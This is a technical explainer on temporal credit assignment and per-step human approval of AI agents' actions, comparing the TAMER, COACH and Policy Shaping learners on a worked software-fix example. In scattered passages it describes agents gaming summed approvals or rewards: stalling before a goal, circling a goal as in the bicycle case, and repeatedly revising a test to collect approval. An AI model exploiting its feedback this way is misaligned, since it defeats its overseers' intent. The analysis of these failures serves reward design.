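# Temporal credit assignment as a model of per-step human approval

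## Credit assignment and the person who approves each step

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later result. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) receives a numerical score (the reward) for its actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. A person who approves or rejects each of an AI agent's steps faces a version of this problem, but has to give or withhold credit before the result is known. Reinforcement learning defines the quantities involved exactly, which makes it possible to state what the person would need to know.

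Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, raised the credit assignment problem in 1961. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, quote his observation that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" and find that later definitions mostly paraphrase him. They explain that credit is hard to distribute because most real tasks take a long time and the feedback, when it comes, carries little information about which actions caused it. The final score is the same whether an agent succeeded through good decisions or luck.

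Credit assignment is hardest when rewards are sparse. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, uses "sparse reward" for problems in which the reward is zero for almost all states and actions, so the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it reaches a goal. A program that repairs software may run fifty commands before it gets any feedback on whether the repair works. Researchers have worked on this for decades, but *SpikeCredit* (2026), a proposal for learning from delayed results, still describes sparse rewards as a fundamental challenge, particularly in control tasks with many steps between action and outcome.

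*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) contrasts the classical backward view of credit (how did previous actions contribute to the current reward?) with a forward view (how will the current action influence future rewards?). Someone reading the log of a finished task can take the backward view and give hindsight feedback, but someone who must answer before the results are in has only the forward view and can give only foresight approval.

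### A small task and the terms that describe it

Suppose an agent must deliver a software fix. It receives a reward of 1 if the fix works and 0 if it does not, with no reward along the way. It can patch the code immediately, which succeeds with probability 0.6, or first write a test that reproduces the fault and then patch. If it writes the test, it uses the test to guide its patch with probability $p$. The fix succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent uses the test and 0.4 if it ignores it.

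A *state*, written $s$, is the situation the agent is in, including everything about it that bears on what can happen next. Here there are two that matter: the start, and the moment after the agent has written the test. An *action*, $a$, is what the agent does in a state. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which it chooses, and it can be random: let this agent pick either opening half the time. The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and the *return* is the sum of rewards from that step on,

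$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. Each further step of delay multiplies a future reward by $\gamma$ once more.

The choice of $\gamma$ affects which moves an agent prefers. *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a corridor of three squares, where an agent gets a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end and plays perfectly after each move. With $\gamma = 0$, only the last move has any value, because future rewards count for nothing. An agent trained this way is a *myopic learner*. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent in the middle square has no reason to prefer walking towards the goal over walking away from it, since it can always turn round and collect the same 1 later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the moves towards the goal are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in turn, so the agent prefers the shortest path. The software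 task is short and has a definite end, so $\gamma = 1$ does no harm there, and the return is 1 or 0.

Three further quantities describe what to expect. The *value* of a state is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from there:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s].$$

The *action value* is the expected return if the agent takes a particular action now and follows its policy afterwards:

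$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a].$$

The *advantage* is the difference between them, and measures how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average in that state:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s).$$

The subscript $\pi$ indicates that all three quantities are relative to a policy. The same half-finished piece of code therefore has a higher value when the agent working on it will finish it well than when it won't.

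In the software task, the action value of writing the test is $0.9p + 0.4(1-p)$, or $0.4 + 0.5p$. If the agent uses its own test four times out of five, $p = 0.8$, and writing the test has a value of 0.8, against 0.6 for patching immediately. The agent picks each option half the time, so the value of the starting state is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$, and the advantages are +0.1 for the test and −0.1 for the immediate patch. The same arithmetic applies one step later, when the agent has written the test and either uses it or does not.

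| State | Action | Probability under the policy | Action value | Value of the state | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Write the test | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| Start | Patch at once | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Test written | Use the test | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Test written | Ignore the test | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The advantages in any state average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action, because the value of a state is the average of its action values under the same weights. An action can therefore succeed more often than not and still have a negative advantage, as patching at once does here. Many learning methods use the advantage directly, making actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable.

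Action value and advantage can differ much more than they do in the software task. In their survey, Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small problem in which the first action alone determines the result. After the right first move, everything the agent does leads to success, so every later action has an action value of 1 and an advantage of 0. These later actions are all optimal even though none of them contributes to the result. Pignatelli and colleagues treat both quantities as usable proxies for credit and find no agreed definition of credit itself. They also warn that action values capture a statistical association between actions and results, which is easier to learn than a causal relation but more likely to fail when the environment changes.

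### Waiting for the result, or bootstrapping

The agent has to estimate values from experience because it isn't given a table like the one above. There are two basic ways to do this.

The first is to wait. The agent runs the task to its end, sees the return, and moves its estimate a little way towards what it saw:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[\,G_t - V(s_t)\,],$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation, and each trial run to the end is a *rollout*. The method makes no assumptions about the states in between. Its weakness, as *Reinforcement Learning* explains, is very high variance, since each return sums up everything random that happened on the way. The software task is about as simple as a task can be, and even there the noise is considerable. With ten rollouts of each opening, the standard error of the difference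 between the two success rates is 0.2, exactly as large as the true difference. A hundred rollouts of each bring it down to about 0.06.

The second way is to judge a step by the estimated value of the state it leads to, without waiting for the end. This is *bootstrapping*. It rests on a consistency condition that any correct value function satisfies: the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Where an estimate violates the condition, the gap is the *temporal-difference error*,

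$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

that is, reward plus discounted next value minus current value. The agent then corrects $V(s_t)$ by $\eta\,\delta_t$. The error is positive when a step went better than expected and negative when it went worse, and it is available one step later, however long the task has still to run.

If the values are correct, the average temporal-difference error for an action equals its advantage. Averaging $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ over everything the environment might do gives the action value, and subtracting $V(s_t)$ leaves the advantage. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) starts from this relationship and replaces the computed error with a human trainer's ratings. In the software task, writing the test always leads to the same state, so the error is always $0 + 0.8 - 0.7 = +0.1$, which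 is exactly the advantage. An immediate patch ends the task, with an error of +0.3 if the fix works and −0.7 if it fails. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, these errors average to −0.1, the advantage of patching.

If the agent writes the test and uses it but the fix still fails, waiting for the result assigns an error of $0 - 0.7 = -0.7$ to the decision to write the test, even though that was the better decision. Bootstrapping assigns +0.1 to that decision and $0 - 0.8 = -0.8$ to the second step, which add up to the same −0.7. The second step was also a good choice, with an advantage of +0.1. Its large negative error comes from bad luck that only more runs will average out, but bootstrapping keeps that bad luck from affecting the errors of earlier steps.

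All of this depends on the intermediate values being right. Suppose the agent's estimate for the state after writing the test were 0.5 instead of 0.8. The error for writing the test would then be −0.2, and the agent would learn to avoid its better option. Waiting for the final score avoids this problem because that score doesn't depend on anyone's estimate.

Between the two extremes, an agent can count real rewards for several steps before bootstrapping, or mix all such estimates with a weight $\lambda$, where $\lambda = 0$ bootstraps after one step and $\lambda = 1$ waits for the end. For training language models, where each token (a word or fragment of one) can count as an action, *Le Critique* (2026) generally recommends keeping $\lambda$ close to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, a poor value estimate makes learning noisier but does not bias it. Lower values rely more on the estimate, so its errors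 affect the training more.

### What the approver sees, and when

The *approver* is the person (or a model standing in for one) who judges each of the agent's steps before its later results are known. The judgment, called the *approval*, may be a yes or no or a number. In the strictest arrangement, the agent proposes an action and runs nothing until the approver answers. In a looser one, the action has already run, and the approver can see its immediate output but not how the task ends.

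The approver sees the task description, the record of earlier steps and the environment's responses to them, the proposed step, and perhaps an explanation written by the agent. This is usually less than the full state, a condition that reinforcement learning calls partial observability. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that choosing on the basis of the current observation alone is suboptimal, and that the agent also needs the history of observations and actions. The approver needs this history too, because a person who sees only the command "apply patch" cannot tell whether a test exists, let alone whether the patch accounts for it.

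Even a full view of the present would leave the main question open. Under sparse reward, $r_t$ is zero at nearly every step, and the action value of such a step reduces to

$$Q_\pi(s_t,a_t) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s_{t+1})].$$

Whether one step is better than another depends on the agent's later actions, the environment's responses, and the approver's own later verdicts. An approver who scored each step only on its immediate reward would give writing a test 0, and could not justify preferring it to any other harmless action that earns no reward yet. Some rejections need little foresight. If the agent proposes to delete the only copy of the code, the approver can see the damage from the command itself. Writing a test is harder to judge, because even a flawless test file is a waste of time if the agent goes on to ignore it.

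So the approver's forecast is partly a forecast about the agent. MacGlashan and colleagues make this point about trainers who rate a learner's individual actions. To give feedback that equals the action value or the advantage, a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner and observe its policy; in practice, the trainer estimates the policy by watching what the learner does. In the software task, the test file doesn't show $p$, the probability that the agent uses its tests, which is four in five for this agent. The approver can learn $p$ by watching the agent work, and can also influence it by refusing a later patch that ignores the test.

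An approver who knows that $p = 0.8$ and the three success rates can calculate that writing the test has a value of 0.8 and patching at once a value of 0.6. But a "yes" to the test could still mean the value of 0.8, the advantage of +0.1, or a reward to the agent in its own right.

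## Theory: approval read as a reward, a value or an advantage

Before choosing a rule for learning from approvals, an agent's designer has to decide what an approval measures. Researchers have used four readings, and the approver has to judge something different under each. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) separates methods that treat feedback as a rating of the current decision by itself from those that treat it as a rating "with respect to some forecast of future behavior". The second group covers both action values and advantages. The fourth reading treats each verdict as fallible evidence about which action is right, rather than as a number.

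### Reward: the learner adds up the approvals

If approval is a reward, the approver scores only what the step itself achieves. In the software task that means 0 for writing a test and 1 for a patch that works. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, call this form of feedback convenient because the trainer does not have to consider future rewards. The learner has to do that instead. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of the action value for every state and action and corrects it after each step:

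$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \eta\,[\,f_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\,].$$

Here $f_t$ is the approval. The bracket is a temporal-difference error that uses the approval as the reward and the value of the best next action as the estimate of later reward. After enough runs, the reward of 1 for a working fix raises the estimate for using the test, which in turn raises the estimate for writing the test.

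This means the approver doesn't have to forecast, but the verdicts are then just the sparse reward again, delivered by a person. In practice trainers tend to give more feedback than that. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Pilarski and colleagues in which a trainer gave a learner rewards of +0.5 or −0.5, and silence counted as 0. The learner found useful policies when the feedback was consistent and worse ones when it was not. If a trainer scores steps by how promising they are, a learner that sums the scores will count the same future success several times.

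### Action value: TAMER takes the highest score

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, assume that the trainer has already taken the future into account. The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, and the same authors developed the framework further in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The learner fits a model $\hat H$ to the scores $H$ it has received, usually by minimising the squared error, and then takes whichever action the model scores highest:

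$$\hat H^* = \arg\min_{\hat H} \sum_t [\hat H(s_t,a_t) - H(s_t,a_t)]^2, \qquad a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H^*(s,a').$$

TAMER does not sum over later steps, so it is a myopic learner, which makes it fast. In Tetris, Knox and Stone's agent cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, and they reported that it learned ten times as fast as the best agents learning without a trainer.

The literature has not settled on a label for TAMER's scores. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), an earlier survey by the same group, classed them as a reward function, and the 2021 survey grouped them with values. The learning rule is the same under both labels. But an agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate score behaves well over a long task only if the scores rank actions by their long-term results, as action values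 do.

The action value also depends on which policy the agent is assumed to follow afterwards. In the 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues take TAMER's score to be roughly the action value under the policy the trainer wants, not the agent's current one. An ideal agent would always use its test, so the trainer would score writing the test at 0.9 instead of 0.8. Both scores are higher than the 0.6 for patching at once, so the better choice here stays the same. But if the agent used its tests only three times in ten, writing the test would have a true action value of $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$, and patching at once would be better. A score of 0.9 would then make the agent's results worse until the trainer had also taught it to use the test. This reading therefore suits a trainer who will also correct the later steps, but is less suitable for an approver if the agent's habits won't change.

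### Advantage: COACH moves the policy in proportion to the feedback

In COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, MacGlashan and colleagues read feedback as the advantage under the agent's current policy. The policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and after each step the learner changes them by

$$\Delta\theta_t = \eta\, f_t\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

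The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction and negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction, in proportion to the score, so a score of zero leaves it unchanged. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for the agent updating more often on frequent actions. Ordinary actor-critic methods use the same kind of rule, but a learned model, the critic, supplies $f_t$ instead of a person.

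This rule has a property that makes the approver's job easier. Suppose the approver adds to every score an amount $b(s)$ that depends on the state and not on the action. Averaged over the actions the policy takes in that state, the extra amount contributes

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

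The probabilities of the available actions always sum to 1, so pushing all of them up equally has no effect. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore state their rule for feedback whose average is $Q_\pi(s,a)$ minus *any* function of the state. Action values and advantages both qualify, since they differ only by $V_\pi(s)$.

The choice does affect how much the updates vary, as the software task shows. Let the agent's one parameter be the log-odds of writing the test. When the agent picks each opening half the time, the fraction in the update is +0.5 for writing the test and −0.5 for patching at once. If the approver gives action values, the parameter moves by $0.5 \times 0.8 = +0.40$ after a test and by $-0.5 \times 0.6 = -0.30$ after an immediate patch (leaving out $\eta$), for an average of +0.05. If the approver gives advantages, it moves by $0.5 \times 0.1 = +0.05$ after a test and by $-0.5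 \times (-0.1) = +0.05$ after an immediate patch. The average is the same, but with action values the parameter swings back and forth, and the agent needs many more runs for the difference between the openings to show.

So the approver only needs to compare the actions available in the same state. It doesn't matter how hard the fault is to fix, or how lenient or severe the approver is, as long as the same leniency applies to every action in that state. But if the approver marks down unfamiliar commands, the bias depends on the action and doesn't cancel out in the comparison. The approver must also still predict where each action would lead.

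There is an exception when feedback also applies to earlier steps. A trainer may comment late or rarely, so COACH can keep an *eligibility trace*, a running and usually fading record of recent gradients, and apply each piece of feedback to the whole record. A bonus for being in a certain state then also rewards the earlier action that led there. Exact advantages avoid this problem because they average to zero in every later state. Shah and colleagues use this to prove that feedback on later steps adds nothing, on average, to the credit of earlier ones.

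### Why praise should fade, and can turn into blame

If the agent writes the test with probability $x$ and otherwise patches at once, the value of the starting state is $0.8x + 0.6(1-x)$. The advantage of writing the test is therefore

$$0.8 - [\,0.8x + 0.6(1-x)\,] = 0.2(1-x).$$

The advantage of writing the test is 0.1 when the agent writes it half the time, 0.02 when it does so nine times in ten, and 0 when it always does. The test is equally useful in each case, but the agent has less room to improve. As the agent writes the test more often, the advantage of patching at once falls from 0 towards −0.2, so a trainer blames the same lapse more once the agent has learned to do better.

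MacGlashan and colleagues use three actions to show that a mediocre action can be praised and later punished. Suppose the agent can also guess at a fix without reading the error message, which works with probability 0.3. If it guesses 90% of the time, and patches at once or writes the test 5% of the time each, the value of the state is 0.34. Patching at once then has an advantage of +0.26 and deserves praise. Once the agent writes the test 90% of the time and takes each of the other actions 5% of the time, the state's value is 0.765 and patching at once has an advantage of about −0.17. The sign changes when the state's value passes 0.6, the value of patching at once. MacGlashan and colleagues also found this kind of reversal in feedback from human participants.

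A trainer using COACH does not have to fade praise deliberately. One who keeps giving 0.8 for the test and 0.6 for the patch differs from the ideal trainer only by an amount that depends on the state alone, and that amount cancels. With TAMER, fading praise can do harm. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward for staying, and it drove forward, because the reward was smaller than the model had predicted and lowered the predicted score for staying below the score for driving. With COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more probable.

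### Evidence: Policy Shaping counts the verdicts

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, take "right" or "wrong" as a statement about whether an action is optimal. They assume the teacher knows the right answer but that each label the agent receives is correct only with probability $C$. If $\Delta_{s,a}$ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action, the probability that the action is optimal is

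$$\frac{C^{\Delta_{s,a}}}{C^{\Delta_{s,a}} + (1-C)^{\Delta_{s,a}}}.$$

With $C = 0.8$, three "right" labels and one "wrong" label give $\Delta = 2$ and a probability of $0.64/(0.64 + 0.04)$, or about 0.94. When only one action per state can be optimal, a second formula also counts labels on the alternatives, so a "wrong" label on patching at once is evidence for the test. The algorithm, called Advise, multiplies the resulting policy by the policy the agent learns from the environment's rewards, so the more certain source has more influence.

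Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that first convert each verdict into a number, using a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. On a scale where 0 is the score of an agent without a teacher, Advise reached 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger when the teacher commented on every step and was always correct. The best of the other methods reached 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher commented on half the steps and was correct 80% of the time, Advise led in Frogger by 0.22 to 0.09 but trailed in Pac-Man by 0.13 to 0.25.

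Advise also needs an estimate of $C$. When $C$ was 0.8 but the agent assumed 0.55, it learned little more than it would have without feedback. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating $C$ can lead to a poor policy when feedback is rare.

The formula assumes that labeling errors are independent, which is a serious weakness for foresight approval. With $C = 0.8$, five "right" labels in a row give a probability of 0.999. But an approver who wrongly expects the agent to use its tests will make the same mistake all five times, so the repeated labels add hardly any information to the first. The count also doesn't measure how much is at stake. A choice between success rates of 0.80 and 0.79 can produce the same labels as a choice between 0.9 and 0.1.

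### Which learner works with which feedback

A learner built for one of these readings can fail when the approver uses another. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with simulated trainers on a grid where the agent had to reach a goal without crossing a row of bad squares. They ran each combination of three learners and three kinds of feedback 99 times.

When the trainer supplied only the task's sparse rewards, Q-learning worked and TAMER could fail. COACH did badly without an eligibility trace. With one it did reasonably well, though it learned more slowly than Q-learning. When the trainer mainly rewarded each optimal action, TAMER did best and COACH came close, but Q-learning did poorly because it could collect more approval by not finishing the task. When the trainer gave advantages, COACH did best. TAMER eventually reached a comparable median, but 29% of its runs never improved in 100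 attempts. Q-learning did poorly for most of the training, and 14% of its runs were still doing badly at the end.

Shah and colleagues considered three kinds of feedback: one-step reward, a label of 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the trainer's target policy, and the advantage. The original COACH ignores the discount factor $\gamma$, which can lead it to the wrong policy. In their example, one route gives a total reward of about 14 but only 4 at first, while the other gives about 10 immediately. The second route is better when $\gamma$ is below 0.6, but COACH behaves as if $\gamma$ were 1 and takes the first. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by $\gamma^t$ and keeps an eligibility trace that does not fade. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback.

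| Learner | Plain reward | Label: matches the target policy or not | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Converges to the best policy | Converges to the target policy | No proof; learned well in a grid test |
| TAMER | Fails | Works with enough exploration | No proof; had difficulty in a grid test |
| Original COACH | Converges, but can be suboptimal if $\gamma < 1$ | Converges, but can be suboptimal if $\gamma < 1$ | Should converge |
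| E-COACH | Proof of convergence | Proof of convergence | Proof of convergence |

TAMER's failure under plain reward is easy to reproduce in the software task. Writing the test earns 0 and patching at once earns 0.6 on average. TAMER chooses the action with the higher score, so it settles on patching at once and never gets the benefit of the test. The approver reported every reward accurately but left the forecasting to the learner, and TAMER does none because it treats the approver's scores as if they already included it.

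The E-COACH results are weaker than the table suggests. Convergence here means reaching a local optimum or, in some cases, a saddle point, and either may be worse than the best policy. The proofs also assume that the trainer supplies the stated quantity exactly and consistently. The supporting experiment used ten simulated runs per learner on a 10 by 10 grid.

The result for labels also requires approvals to continue forever, because Shah and colleagues give the target policy a value of $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$. If the task ends at the goal, the approvals end too, and a learner that sums them may learn to delay reaching the goal. Q-learning failed this way in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulation, although the later proof implies that it should succeed.

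### What a yes or no keeps of the number

Many approval systems collect only a yes or no. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, limit the trainer's feedback to −1, 0 (no comment) and 1 in a version of COACH for neural networks. They note that such feedback gives the learner only a direction to move in. That can still be enough, since their agents learned tasks in Minecraft with 10 to 15 minutes of interaction.

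A yes or no shows only whether a step meets some threshold, so its meaning depends on where the approver sets that threshold. One option is a fixed threshold on action value, such as "approve if the task will succeed with probability at least 0.7". Another is to approve any step whose advantage is zero or more. At the start of the software task the two rules agree, because the value of that state happens to be 0.7. The table shows how they differ when the situation changes. In the first three rows the agent picks each opening half the time, and in the last it guesses 90% of the time, as in the earlier example.

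| Situation | Action value of writing the test | Action value of patching at once | Value of the state | Approved with a bar of 0.7 | Approved with a bar at zero advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Test only | Test only |
| Agent uses its tests only half the time | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.625 | Neither | Test only |
| Easier fault | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.825 | Both | Test only |
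| Agent usually guesses | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.34 | Test only | Both |

The fixed bar of 0.7 blocks good steps when the task is hard or the agent is unreliable, because even the best available action falls short of it. When the task is easy, it passes bad steps, because even a careless action can clear it. A bar at zero advantage adjusts to the difficulty of the state, but it compares each step with the agent's average action in that state, so mediocre steps pass if the agent is bad.

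A very good agent causes the opposite problem: once it always writes the test, the advantage of doing so is zero, and an approver whose forecasts err slightly in either direction will reject about half of its best steps. Also, because the advantages in a state average to zero, at least one action always passes the zero-advantage bar, even if every option is dangerous and the agent should stop. An approver who must be able to stop the agent therefore has a strong reason to keep a fixed bar as well.

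The choice of bar also affects what the agent can learn from the verdicts. In the second and third rows, the fixed bar gives both openings the same verdict. Scored as +1 or −1, that verdict depends only on the state, so it cancels in COACH's update and the agent learns nothing about which opening is better. The bar at zero advantage gives the openings different verdicts in both rows. In the last row, however, it gives both a yes, although writing the test has an advantage of 0.46 and patching at once only 0.26. The agent learns to stop guessing but not, at first, which alternative to prefer. It can learn that once the value of the state has risen past 0.6, when an approver who has kept up with the agent's progress starts refusing the immediate patch.

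## Theory: why approvals of promising steps must not be added up like rewards

An approver usually approves a step because it makes a good result more likely. A learner that adds up these approvals as rewards counts the same expected success again at every step, so its total reward grows the longer it takes.

This distortion can be large in the software task. Suppose that after writing its test, the agent can also revise the test, which makes no difference to the fix and leaves the agent in the same state. That state has a value of 0.8, so revising also has an action value of 0.8. If the approver scores steps by action value, the scores for ten revisions add up to 8, while a working fix earns a reward of 1. The advantage of revising is $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$, so if the approver scores steps by advantage instead, the scores for ten revisions add up to 0.

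| Route through the task | Probability of success | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the test, use it | 0.9 | 1.7 | +0.2 |
| Write the test, revise it ten times, use it | 0.9 | 9.7 | +0.2 |
| Patch at once | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Write the test, ignore it | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

Summing action values ranks the routes in the wrong order even without a loop. Writing the test and then ignoring it is the worst route in the table, but its sum is twice that of patching at once. Summing advantages ranks the routes correctly, and each sum equals the route's probability of success minus 0.7, the value of the starting state.

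### The performance difference identity

This match follows from a general result, the performance difference identity, which Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, credit to Kakade and Langford (2002). Let $\mu$ be a fixed reference policy, the one the approver has in mind when forecasting the continuation, and let $\pi$ be the policy the agent actually follows. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of $\pi$ from the start. By definition,

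$$A_\mu(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}[\,r_t + \gamma V_\mu(s_{t+1})\,] - V_\mu(s_t).$$

Now add up these advantages, with discounting, along a run of $\pi$ that ends after $T$ steps. The value of each state in the middle of the run appears twice, once with a plus sign as the next state and once with a minus sign as the current state. These terms cancel, and only the first and last values remain:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t A_\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^T V_\mu(s_T)] - V_\mu(s_0).$$

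A finished task has no further reward to offer, so $V_\mu(s_T) = 0$. The value of the starting state is $J(\mu)$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t A_\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big] = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

Nothing the agent does changes $J(\mu)$, so the policy with the highest summed advantages also has the highest return. Action values are advantages plus state values, so summing them gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t Q_\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big] = J(\pi) - J(\mu) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t V_\mu(s_t)\Big].$$

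The last term adds a bonus every time the agent visits a promising state. An agent that writes the test and ignores it gets 0.7 for the starting state and 0.8 for the next one, which raises its sum from −0.3 to 1.2.

The identity requires the run to finish. If a time limit stops the agent while it is still revising, its advantages add up to $0.8 - 0.7 = +0.1$. This is higher than the −0.1 for patching at once, even though the agent has delivered nothing. The training program has to correct this by subtracting the remaining 0.8 when time runs out. With $\gamma = 1$, each revision has an advantage of 0, so the agent also has no incentive to finish sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each revision has an advantage of $0.99 \times 0.8 - 0.8 = -0.008$, so delay slightly lowers the total.

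Rounding the advantages to a yes or no also breaks the identity. Suppose the approver gives +1 to any step with an advantage of zero or more and −1 to the rest. Writing the test and ignoring it then earns $1 - 1 = 0$, which is more than the −1 for patching immediately. Revising the test has an advantage of exactly zero, so it earns +1 every time. A threshold of zero advantage may be a sensible way to decide which steps to allow, but the resulting verdicts are unsafe to add up.

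### Potential-based shaping

The same cancellation appears in earlier work on *shaping*, which means adding extra rewards to a task to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer starts from a potential, $\Phi(s)$, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

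$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over three steps with $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards are

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

In general, this sum telescopes to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the final state has a potential of zero, every run from the same start receives the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the extra rewards cannot change which policy is best. If the designer chooses $\Phi = V_\mu$, then $r + F$ is the temporal-difference error from the software task, and its average for each action is the advantage.

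Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other added reward for moving between states can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lacked this form. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) recounts one from Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal. The agent learned to circle the goal indefinitely, collecting reward without arriving. A potential-based reward would have subtracted as much when the agent moved away from the goal as it added when the agent moved closer.

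Potentials also work when the approver's forecasts are wrong. As in the earlier bootstrapping example, an approver who values the state after writing the test at 0.5 instead of 0.8 gives that step −0.2. The next step's score is then the final result minus 0.5, so the two scores still add up to the result minus 0.7. A learner that sums the scores can recover from the bad forecast because the sum includes the real result. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with the potentials as its action values, so the approver's forecasts act as initial estimates that the learner can correct from experience.

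This protection requires the approver's forecasts to be consistent from one step to the next. Suppose the approver expects every revision to raise the value of the state from 0.8 to 0.85, but afterwards values it at 0.8 again. Each revision then earns +0.05, and twenty of them earn as much as a working fix. One way to avoid this is for the approver to value each state reached and a program to calculate the differences, but then each approval must wait until the next state is seen.

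### Any policy's advantage can serve, but its action values may not

The reference policy $\mu$ does not have to be good. Suppose the agent uses its tests only three times in ten, so that writing the test is worth 0.55 and patching at once is worth 0.6. If the agent picks each half the time, the starting state is worth 0.575. The advantage of writing the test is then −0.025, and a myopic learner would patch at once. But using the test afterwards has an advantage of $0.9 - 0.55 = +0.35$, so the two steps together total +0.325, compared with +0.025 for patching. A learner that sums advantages therefore finds the best route even though the approver's forecast is based on a careless agent.

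Jia and colleagues extend this to advantages that a designer has to estimate. They analyse an approach in which Setlur and colleagues estimate advantages from rollouts and fit a step-level reward model, a trained model that scores each intermediate step. A learner then maximises the sum of the model's scores. Suppose the task has $H$ steps, the model's scores have a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the training data, and the learner comes within $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ of the highest possible sum. The true return is then at most

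$$2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$$

below the best achievable. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy could take some step more often than that step occurs in the training data. If the data lack a step that some policy would take, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee disappears. The proof also assumes that the learner knows how actions change the state and has only the rewards left to learn.

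The guarantee is weak for long tasks. $C$ is never below 1, so in a task of 50 steps a root-mean-square error of just 0.01 makes the first term at least 1. Jia and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 or more excludes no possible loss. The bound describes the worst case, and actual losses may be much smaller.

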